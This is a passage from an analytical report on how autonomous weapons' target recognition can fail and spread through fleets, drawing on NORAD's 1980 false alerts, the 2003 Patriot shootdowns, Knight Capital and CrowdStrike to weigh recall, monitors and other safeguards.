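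Built-in limits also cannot adjust to later events. If two armies agree to a ceasefire an hour after one of them scatters mines with 15-day timers, the mines remain active. According to the Army manual that GAO quotes, such mines blow up after 80 to 100 per cent of the set time, so most would stay dangerous for at least 12 days. A 4-hour timer would be much safer but useless to a commander who wanted to block a road for a week.

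A built-in limit is still better than recall for some faults. If a weapon is attacking the wrong targets and nobody has noticed, nobody will order it to stop, but a time limit or a cap on attacks will eventually stop it. A limit will also stop a weapon that is beyond radio range, where a recall order cannot reach it. However, a recall that gets through can stop the attacks before the weapon reaches its limit, and so prevent more of the harm.

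Armed forces have not always accepted built-in limits as a substitute for control. GAO found that some US commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass, and a joint military report said they feared both the older mines, which had no timers, and the scatterable ones. Army officials wanted a way to switch the older mines on and off remotely. The US Navy's nuclear Mk 45 torpedo had no exploder that could set off the warhead on contact. Only a signal sent from the submarine along a wire could detonate it.

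## How target recognition can suddenly fail towards false positives

An autonomous weapon relies on its recogniser, the software that labels objects as targets, to identify a tank. A runtime monitor cannot check whether the object is really a tank. If a fault makes the recogniser label almost everything as a target, the weapon will attack almost anything it finds until something stops it.

### From a sensor reading to a target

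A typical recogniser works in four steps:

1. A sensor turns the scene into numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image.
2. The software picks out regions that may contain an object.
3. It gives each region a score between 0 and 1. The score is higher the more the region resembles the targets in its training data.
4. It compares the score with a threshold, such as 0.9, and labels the region a target if the score is at least that high.

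With a lower detection threshold, a system catches more real targets but also more things that look like them. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes this trade-off in fire-detection cameras, where very strict limits on missed fires led to many false alarms. The harmless pictures with the highest scores included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp.

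Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's quality, hides the trade-off between missed targets and false positives because it combines results from many thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it does not directly give the miss rate or how many false positives occur at the threshold in use. An army that knows only a weapon's average precision does not know how often the weapon will mistake a bus for a tank.

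### Two kinds of near-total failure

The phrase "near-total false positives" can describe two failures. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that a recogniser labels as targets. If this rate is close to 100 per cent, almost every non-target in view is at risk of attack. The false alarm share is the share of "target" labels that are wrong. When real targets are very rare, this share can approach 100 per cent even if the recogniser rejects most non-targets.

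If p is the share of objects that are targets, d the share of real targets that the recogniser detects, and f the false positive rate, then:

false alarm share = f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + d × p)

Suppose a weapon examines 100,000 objects, of which 1 in 1,000 is a target. Its recogniser detects 95 per cent of targets and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The table compares this case with two worse ones.

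| | Normal operation | False positive rate jumps to 98% | Same recogniser, but only 1 object in 100,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets labelled | 95 | 95 | About 1 |
| Non-targets labelled | 999 | 97,902 | 1,000 |
| All "target" labels | 1,094 | 97,997 | About 1,001 |
| False alarm share | 91% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Even in normal operation, about 91 per cent of the recogniser's target labels are wrong. Cutting that to 10 per cent would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 9,500. The original recogniser would be wrong in only about 1 in 100 target labels over an armoured column in which half the objects are targets. A weapon that does well on a test range full of tanks can therefore do badly over a town, where a much smaller share of the objects are targets.

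When the false positive rate jumps to 98 per cent, the share of target labels that are false alarms rises only from 91 to 99.9 per cent, but the number of labels grows about 90 times. The weapon would then attack almost everything in view until it ran out of ammunition. If the targets leave the area, nearly every label is also wrong, but the number of labels falls slightly and nothing inside the weapon has changed.

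### What could cause a jump

| Cause | How the failure usually begins |
|---|---|
| Failed sensor or chip | Suddenly, and sometimes intermittently |
| Wrong threshold or unit | Suddenly, when someone loads the setting |
| Faulty software update | Suddenly, on the first use after the update |
| Broken friend-or-foe signal | Suddenly, for one aircraft or for all of them, depending on which end fails |
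| Scene unlike the training data | Gradually as fog thickens, or suddenly when the weapon crosses into new terrain |
| Deliberate deception | Suddenly, wherever the enemy has placed decoys or misleading patterns |

A mistake over units is the simplest way to reach 98 per cent. Suppose an update makes the recogniser output scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, while the threshold stays at 0.9. An object that would have scored 0.02 now scores 2, which is above the threshold, so the weapon treats it as a target. The opposite mistake, a threshold of 90 with scores that never exceed 1, would make the weapon attack nothing.

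Hardware faults can also cause either false positives or missed targets. Sensor damage can cause blur, noise and pixelation, according to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025). If a broken camera produces a blank image, every region gets roughly the same score, and the recogniser labels either every region or none as a target.

A gradual change in the scores can produce a steep rise in false positives. Suppose the raw scores of non-targets follow a bell curve and designers set the threshold so that 1 per cent exceed it. A fault, such as a sensor that slowly overheats, then adds the same amount to every score. The table gives that amount in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve.

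| Amount added to every score | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 37% |
| 3 standard deviations | 75% |
| 4.4 standard deviations | 98% |

The first standard deviation of drift adds 8 percentage points to the false positive rate, and the third adds 38. An operator who saw only occasional reports could reasonably describe this steady drift as a sudden failure.

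### Why a neural network can be confident and wrong

Many neural networks turn their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For each class i with raw score z:

probability of class i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

A network might be trained to recognise only tanks, trucks and empty ground. If its raw scores for these classes are 4, 1.5 and 1 respectively, the tank probability is 88 per cent. If unusual lighting doubles all three scores, the probability rises to 99 per cent, although the picture contains no new evidence of a tank. The three probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent even when the picture shows something outside those classes, such as a combine harvester, and most of that 100 per cent may go to "tank".

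*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) addresses this problem with a training method called VOS. A detector trained with VOS rejected 63 per cent more unfamiliar objects than a standard detector trained on driving scenes. A detector's high confidence may also come partly from an object's surroundings. In *Out-of-the-box* (2025), 62 per cent of detections by YOLO, a common model, depended on at least some pixels outside the box it had drawn around the object.

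A detector's confidence can stay reliable when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) took detectors trained only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The YOLO detectors' confidence stayed well matched to how often they were right. But bad weather mostly changes how familiar objects look, so this was a milder test than showing the network objects it has never encountered.

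### Tests in unfamiliar scenes

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors of nine types to find two kinds of landmine lying on the ground in images from Italy, then tested them on images from Italy and the United States. They chose each detector's threshold using Italian images and kept it for the American ones. At most 12.5 per cent of any detector's labels were wrong in the Italian tests, but in the American tests 11 of the 35 detectors got more than half of their labels wrong.

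| Detector | False alarm share, Italy | False alarm share, US | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Nano | 12.5% | 67.6% | 83.4% | 36.2% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 6.8% | 11.7% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 8.9% | 2.2% | 76.4% | 36.1% |

These figures imply that, for every 100 real mines, YOLOv12-Nano's false labels rose from about 12 to 76, while its correct labels fell from 83 to 36. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of images may contain different amounts of empty ground. D-FINE-XLarge missed almost as many American mines but made hardly any false reports, so the same change of scene can lead one detector to many false reports and another mainly to missed mines. None of the detectors came close to labelling everything as a mine.

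In another experiment, the change of scene mainly caused misses. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, made 131,885 altered images from 4,952 everyday photographs, for example by moving or rotating an object or replacing its background. When they gave single objects new natural backgrounds, five detectors missed 90 to 227 per cent more objects than before, while false positives fell by 33 to 61 per cent. The choice of backgrounds probably contributed to that fall, because the researchers picked ones with no detectable objects, which left less for the detectors to mislabel.

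Deception can also push target recognition towards false positives. When *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested detectors against misleading patches, the standard ones failed mostly by missing objects, even on driving scenes unlike those used to design the patches. But on those scenes, some models that combine vision and language more often put the object in the wrong place or gave it the wrong name, which a later stage of the software cannot detect.

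In these tests, an unfamiliar scene usually made a detector miss objects and sometimes caused many more false alarms. A jump to nearly 100 per cent false positives seems more likely to come from a failed part, a wrong setting or a bad update. There is no publicly documented case of a fleet of AI weapons failing this way, and in 2016 Scharre described many weapons failing at once only as a risk. The V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk is at most a small and unconfirmed example. Armed forces seldom publish such failures, so the best evidence comes from two older systems.

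### The false missile attacks of June 1980

In June 1980, American warning displays twice showed a mass missile attack that did not exist. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian body, collected data from radars and satellites and passed it to other command posts. One of these was Strategic Air Command (SAC), which had nuclear bombers on alert. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to the president, gives the sequence on 3 June:

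| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's count showed 2, then quickly jumped to 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The national command centre's display began to show 200, and soon 220 that had supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | Senior officers ended their conference on the threat |
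| 33 minutes | SAC ended its alert |

During the conference, Pacific Command also launched its airborne command post. No SAC bomber took off.

The fault was in a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. When there were no missiles, it should have sent a string of zeros, but it began inserting 2s at random. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending blank missile warnings, and a faulty component wrote numbers into the blanks. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* repeats, with some caution, the explanation that the part was a 46-cent chip.

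Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the same boards also displayed direct reports from the radars and satellites, which showed no attack. NORAD's own missile display received its data by another route and never showed the false attack. Comparing independent sources worked, although cancelling the alert took half an hour.

The first automatic safeguard did not work as well. After 3 June, engineers changed the program to recognise a repeat of the error. When a similar error occurred on 6 June, the new check did not catch it immediately, and SAC crews started their engines again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later added checks that each outgoing message matched the incoming data, and stopped using blank warnings as test messages.

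The sensors in this case correctly showed no missiles, so no recogniser failed. An autonomous weapon could fail in a similar way if a faulty part between the recogniser and the firing circuit changed "no target" to "target". Testing only the recogniser, however thoroughly, would not reveal the fault.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army missile defence system, classified objects using programmed criteria rather than a neural network. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) blames several failures, including the criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The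 known Iraqi threat would have justified narrower criteria.

A friend-or-foe system should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies in code. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because the power supply to its equipment had failed, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had found the equipment working before the engines started. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

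The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

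Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who later studied the shootdowns for the Army. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

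According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command said instead that a battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that a coordination centre had then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. If Hawley is right, better classification of the jet would not have prevented the incident, because the system was aiming at something that wasn't there.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the officer had had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, and a crew that didn't know this would not have known to use the abort command.

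After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the campaign. The order worked because human crews received and obeyed it. It also left them little chance of stopping a ballistic missile in time, but luckily no more came.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls:

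- The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.
- Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more human control over the system's main actions. Crews also needed different training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened their skills in keeping track of aircraft.

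The base-rate problem arose in the war, when Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If that means at least two million, the two shootdowns are no more than one per million observations. Yet by Hawley's count, 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

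### Catching a jump from inside the weapon

A weapon could detect a large jump in its false positive rate by counting how often it labels an object a "target". Suppose the recogniser in the worked example examines 100 objects a minute. It would normally report about 1.1 targets a minute, but about 98 if its false positive rate jumped to 98 per cent. A monitor that blocked the firing circuit at the tenth label in any one minute would act within about six seconds of the jump. If labels occur independently, the monitor would be triggered by chance only about once in 4 million minutes, or more than seven years of continuous flight.

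Smaller rises are much harder to catch. If the false positive rate went from 1 to 5 per cent, the recogniser would report about five targets a minute, and the alarm would take nearly half an hour on average to go off. By then the recogniser would have produced more than 100 wrong labels. The alarm might not go off at all for a failure like YOLOv12-Nano's on American ground, where new false labels largely replaced the correct ones. By the earlier estimate, its total number of labels for every 100 mines rose only from about 95 to 112.

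The alarm also goes off when there really are many targets. If 20 enemy vehicles came into view within a minute, a weapon that was working correctly would stop at the tenth. An enemy could exploit this by setting out cheap decoys. A wrongful stop usually means a missed opportunity for a drone that hunts vehicles, but it could shut down a missile defence during the mass attack it was built to stop. Designers of a missile defence would therefore have to set the limit much higher or do without one.

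Scharre's article in Defense One suggests modelling the response to an alarm on stock-market "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices plunge. Regulators introduced them after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Scharre proposes a similar halt for autonomous weapons, with people deciding what happens next. That requires a working communications link. Without one, the weapon must either stay stopped or resume by itself, and resuming would bring back the risk that the alarm was meant to remove.

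A second, independent sensor can help distinguish a fault from a mass attack. Suppose the weapon fires only if a camera and a heat sensor both identify a target, and each detects 95 per cent of targets with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 0.01 per cent. Among the same 100,000 objects, the weapon would label about 90 real targets and 10 non-targets, so the share of false alarms would fall from 91 to 10 per cent. If the camera then started labelling everything as a target, the heat sensor would still reject 99 per cent of non-targets. But both checks could fail together if they shared a processor or a threshold file, and both might mistake a warm civilian truck for a target.

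Designers can also test the recogniser during flight by feeding it stored pictures with known answers. If it labels an empty field as a target, the monitor blocks the firing circuit. This test would catch a wrong threshold or a bad update, but it would miss errors caused by unfamiliar objects or by a broken camera, which the stored pictures bypass. The weapon should not be able to fire while the test is running, in case it mistakes a stored picture for a real target. NORAD's false alarms began as routine test messages in the same format as real warnings.

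## How one fault spreads through a fleet before it can be stopped

If one weapon's recogniser starts labelling almost everything as a target, the weapon's ammunition limits the damage. But an army that buys 500 of these weapons will normally install the same recogniser in all of them. If the fault is in the software, all 500 have it, and the army has to stop every one.

### Why identical weapons fail together

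In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes many units fail together. Scharre recounts how, in 2011, tsunami waves more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. The extra generators gave little protection because one flood could reach nearly all of them.

Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain at those rates. Most might never matter, but every aircraft with the same version would carry all of them.

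A shared flaw may not change the average number of failures, but it changes how they are distributed. Suppose each of 500 weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a serious fault on a mission. The table compares faults that affect each weapon independently with a fault that affects all of them or none.

| | Separate faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty weapons per mission | 0.5 | 0.5 |
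| Missions with at least one faulty weapon | 39% | 0.1% |
| Missions with ten or more faulty weapons | About 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

When weapons develop faults separately, the army often loses control of one or two and learns to expect it. If the whole fleet shares a fault, 999 missions in 1,000 go perfectly, but in the other one the army loses control of every weapon. A long record of successful missions is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

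Human errors are more independent of one another than errors in copies of the same program. Scharre argues that people are "idiosyncratic", so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The rules required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction, and he was right. Another officer might have followed the rules, but every copy of a program that followed them would have reported an attack.

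The opinion piece in Common Dreams compares a human error to posting a letter and an algorithm's error to tweeting. The comparison best fits the example in the piece, a single targeting algorithm used across a continent. An army with several kinds of weapon, each running different software, would be less exposed to a single fault.

The cause of an accident determines how many other weapons are suspect. The cause of the 2007 South African gun accident, for example, is disputed. If a part jammed or broke, the army could inspect its other guns and expect to find most of them sound. If the software caused the accident, every gun running that software would have the same flaw. Only one gun malfunctioned, which fits a mechanical fault better but doesn't settle the dispute, because a software flaw may appear only in conditions that the other guns hadn't encountered.

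### Three routes through a fleet

A fault can affect many weapons because they all have the same flaw and meet the same conditions. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a computer failure when crossing the international date line. Scharre wrote that all their onboard computer systems shut down, though in a later talk about *Army of None* he said most did. The fighters got back only because they could stay with a tanker aircraft with different systems. The fault did not have to spread from one fighter to another for all of them to fail, so removing a weapon's antenna does not protect against this kind of fault.

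An update can also install a new flaw in every weapon at once. An enemy might do this by planting malicious software while the weapons are connected for maintenance. Scharre therefore calls it strange to cut the operator's link out of fear of hackers. Hackers would have one less way in, but the owner could not regain control if they got in another way.

The third way a fault can spread is through a network on which weapons share targets. If one drone's camera fails and the drone reports a tank where there is none, other drones may attack that spot even though their own cameras work. This can happen even when the operator has lost contact with the drones, because they only need a working link to one another.

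Jamming can easily block an operator's signal to the drones without blocking the signals between them. In the earlier example, a jammer 1 km from a drone drowned out an operator 10 km away. If a second drone flies 100 metres from the first, with a transmitter and antenna equal to the jammer's, its signal arrives 100 times as strong as the jammer's. The drones could go on sharing false targets while the jammer blocked the operator's order to stop.

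The false missile alerts of June 1980 spread in a similar way, from one faulty computer to several command posts. Duty officers there could check the alerts against an independent source. A drone could likewise use its own camera to confirm every target reported by another drone before attacking. That would catch errors from the other drone's broken camera, but not from a flaw in the recognition software that both drones use.

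Cutting the links between weapons would stop faults from spreading through them, but it would also remove some protection. The Defense Science Board complained that the Patriot batteries in 2003 shared too little information to correct one another's mistakes. A network can also spread an order to stop. If the order reaches one drone at the edge of a jammed area, that drone can pass it to its neighbours.

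### Counting the wrong attacks

The expected number of wrong attacks by a fleet of single-use weapons depends on four quantities: the number of weapons N, the number of non-targets λ that each meets per hour, the false positive rate q, and the time to stop T in hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each weapon mislabels an average of λ × q objects an hour, or λqT in the time it takes to stop the fleet.
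2. If these mistakes come independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a weapon makes none in that time is e^(−λqT).
3. A single-use weapon destroys itself in its first attack, so it makes one wrong attack with probability 1 − e^(−λqT), and never more than one.
4. Adding up the whole fleet gives:

expected wrong attacks = N × (1 − e^(−λqT))

The weapons have the same q because they run the same software, but each encounters different objects at different times. The table compares a recogniser that works normally with one whose false positive rate has jumped for any of the reasons in the previous section. The figures of 500 weapons and six non-targets an hour are invented.

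| Time to stop | Wrong attacks at q = 0.5% | Wrong attacks at q = 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Fewer than 1 | 47 |
| 5 minutes | About 1 | 194 |
| 15 minutes | About 4 | 385 |
| 30 minutes | About 7 | 474 |

With the faulty recogniser, half the fleet has made a wrong attack after about seven minutes, and fewer and fewer weapons are left to stop after that. Cutting the time to stop from 30 minutes to 15 prevents only 89 of the 474 wrong attacks, while cutting it from 15 minutes to 5 prevents another 191. An army that needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and send the order therefore gains little from a kill switch.

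The number of wrong attacks depends as much on the surroundings as on the time. Over a town where each weapon encounters 60 non-targets an hour instead of six, the fleet can make 496 wrong attacks in five minutes.

These figures are somewhat too high for a real battle. Some weapons would be used up on genuine targets before they could make a mistake. Others would crash or be shot down, and several might strike the same bus.

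Even with a low false positive rate, a fleet can make many mistaken attacks if it meets enough objects. Scharre points out that policymakers might reasonably consider a weapon safe if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces. If that chance applied to each encounter, a campaign with millions of encounters could still include hundreds of such attacks.

Reusable weapons can make more than one wrong attack each, so ammunition sets the limit. If each carries M shots, the expected total is at most:

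N × (the smaller of M and λqT)

If 50 drones each carried eight missiles, encountered six non-targets an hour and attacked 98% of them (q = 98%), they would make about 147 wrong attacks in half an hour. If nobody could stop them for four hours, they would fire all 400 missiles. A software cap on attacks would lower M, the maximum number of attacks, without changing how many missiles the drones carry.

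### Knight Capital's failed repair

Knight Capital's runaway trading in 2012 shows how people can spread a fault while trying to stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, describes the sequence of events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

In late July, Knight began copying new code to its eight order-routing servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the setting would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

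Power Peg itself had a fault that nobody knew about. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the old function.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven good servers, thinking this might help. Those servers still held the old function, Power Peg, which then began running on them as well. The millions of trades that followed came from only 212 customer orders.

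Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9.30. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The tool they were watching could not stop the orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

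The repair raised N while T was still running. Something similar could happen if an army responded to a faulty drone by returning its whole fleet to an older version of the software. The comparison has limits, because Knight lost money, which its owners could replace, and its servers stayed connected to the people trying to fix them. Drones without receivers could not get any repair in flight, good or bad.

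### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on other organisations' computers and receives new data files several times a day. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that crashed Windows computers, and it corrected the file at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each of the 78 minutes before the correction.

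According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The computer crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

The mismatch had been there since February. Every earlier test and file had used a "wildcard" for the 21st item, meaning that any value would do, so the software had never needed to read it. The tool that checked new files also assumed that there would be 21 items. Five months of trouble-free use were no evidence that the software could read the 21st item safely. A weapon's recogniser could likewise have a flaw that goes unnoticed until the conditions that trigger it occur.

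The fault spread in little more than an hour. Correcting the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded the faulty version but did not revive those that had crashed. Someone had to apply the fix by hand on each computer unless an organisation's administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, close to the normal level.

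CrowdStrike's update shows how quickly a central supplier can install the same flaw in millions of machines, and how hard it is to repair a machine that no longer accepts instructions. Technicians can at least reach a crashed computer, which they could not do with a drone in flight. The update made computers stop working, however. Drones whose software failed in the same way might fall on people, but they would not go on choosing targets. Knight's servers are a better comparison for a weapon that keeps attacking.

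The update also shows that a fleet can fail together without artificial intelligence. CrowdStrike says the faulty file belonged to a part of the product separate from its AI models. The crash occurred because the software expected 21 inputs but received 20.

### When opposing systems provoke each other

Besides faults within one army's weapons, Scharre worries about weapons on opposing sides reacting to each other. Neither side will show the other its software, so nobody can test beforehand how their weapons will interact.

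Scharre's model is the flash crash of May 2010. According to the first official report, an automated program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and other firms' high-speed programs reacted by driving prices down further. Other researchers disputed that account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that pause trading, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In a war, nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

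Self-defence rules could draw weapons into a similar exchange. In a setting Scharre calls "fail-dangerous", a vehicle that loses its communications link attacks only targets that people have already approved, but it may shoot back if attacked. The rule is reasonable for one vehicle, but if both sides use it, one mistaken shot can draw a reply, and that reply another. In his talk on *Army of None*, Scharre recalled that China had once seized an American underwater drone and later returned it. He then imagined a Chinese robot attempting the seizure, and an American one programmed to shoot at anything that tried to grab it.

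Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how many replies each attack provokes. If the average is k, and k is less than 1, a single mistaken attack leads to this many attacks in all:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Suppose each attack triggers k further attacks on average. If k is 0.5, one attack leads to an average total of two, counting the first, and if k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and on average the exchange continues until ammunition runs out or someone stops it. If k is 2 and rounds are two minutes apart, there would be 63 attacks after ten minutes. These values are invented, and nobody has measured k for real weapons.

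During the 2003 Iraq campaign, a friendly Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and Scharre does not report any further shots. With a person in the cockpit and a crew at the battery, the attack did not lead to others.

In the talk on *Army of None*, Scharre said that a "flash war" between physical weapons was probably not that plausible, for the same reason that he expects accidents with them to unfold slowly. He was more concerned about cyberspace. But when jamming has cut vehicles' links and they are following their self-defence rules, their operators cannot reach them, however slowly the vehicles move.

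### What the remedies take out of the formula

An army can limit the effects of a shared fault without speeding up recall. The table applies three possible measures to the earlier example, in which 500 single-use weapons have a false positive rate of 98 per cent and take half an hour to stop.

| Measure | What it changes | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 474 |
| Smaller warheads | The harm from each attack | 474 |
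| A first wave of 25 weapons | N, if the army sees the fault before launching the rest | 24 |
| Five software versions, 100 weapons with each | N for any one fault | 95 |

Smaller warheads don't change any term in the formula, but they can matter more than any of them. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone armed with a pistol. The benefit disappears if the army uses its savings to buy more weapons. Replacing each weapon with ten that carry a tenth of the explosive would raise the number of wrong attacks from 474 to more than 4,700. Even a weapon that is small by military standards can do serious harm, as when a single attack drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

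Staggering a release means sending an update, or a launch order, to a few weapons first and watching what happens. CrowdStrike adopted this remedy after its failure. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* describes "deployment rings", each of which a new file must pass before it goes further, and new controls that let customers decide how they receive updates. If the company had sent the July file to a small group of computers first, it would very probably have seen them crash.

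Launching in small waves exposes a fault only if the first wave reports back and meets the conditions that trigger it. Knight also released its code in stages, but the dangerous setting wasn't in use until 1 August, so the fault didn't appear before then. Drones without a link cannot report, so their owner would need another aircraft to watch the results. Small waves also give up the main advantage of a mass attack, since the defenders face 25 drones at a time instead of 500. Testing each update on a few weapons before the battle would still allow all 500 to attack together, but a test range may not reproduce the conditions they will meet in battle.

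Using different software across a fleet limits how many machines one fault can affect. The tanker that accompanied the F-22s kept working at the date line because it had different systems. CrowdStrike reports that the July file did not affect computers running Linux or macOS. In the landmine tests described earlier, the same move from Italian to American ground led to many false reports from some detectors and hardly any from others.

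More versions also mean more chances for one of them to be faulty. If each of the five has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a mission, independently of the others, some version fails about once in 200 missions. The average number of faulty weapons is the same as with a single version, but losing the whole fleet is far less likely, provided the versions are truly different. Five recognisers trained on the same photographs might all mistake the same kind of tractor for a tank. Each version also needs its own tests. Mixed software is safer only if someone keeps track of what every version does with every order, since Knight's trouble began because two versions gave one setting different meanings.

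People can also make the same mistake at the same time. Soldiers who receive the same false report or bad order may all attack the wrong village, and training can give them the same bad habits, as it gave Patriot crews too much trust in their system. Scharre's claim that human errors are separate is therefore strongest for what individuals see and judge for themselves, and weaker for what their commanders tell them.

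Members of a human force can also share a high chance of making the same error. This doesn't reduce the harm autonomous weapons would do, but it does raise the human level of harm they are compared with. Human crews can usually be stopped sooner, though, because they can question an order, notice that they have hit the wrong thing, and hear a new order over the radio. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft in 2003, because the conditions that led it to mistake a Tornado aircraft for a missile were likely to occur again.

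## What law and military policy require on stopping a weapon

No treaty in force specifically requires an army to be able to recall an autonomous weapon. The nearest rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

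The F-15E crew who steered their weapon away from a church in Serbia did what this rule requires, although the United States has never joined the protocol. They could do so because they saw the steeple, had the authority to abort, and had a working link to the weapon. An autonomous weapon may have no such link and no one monitoring it.

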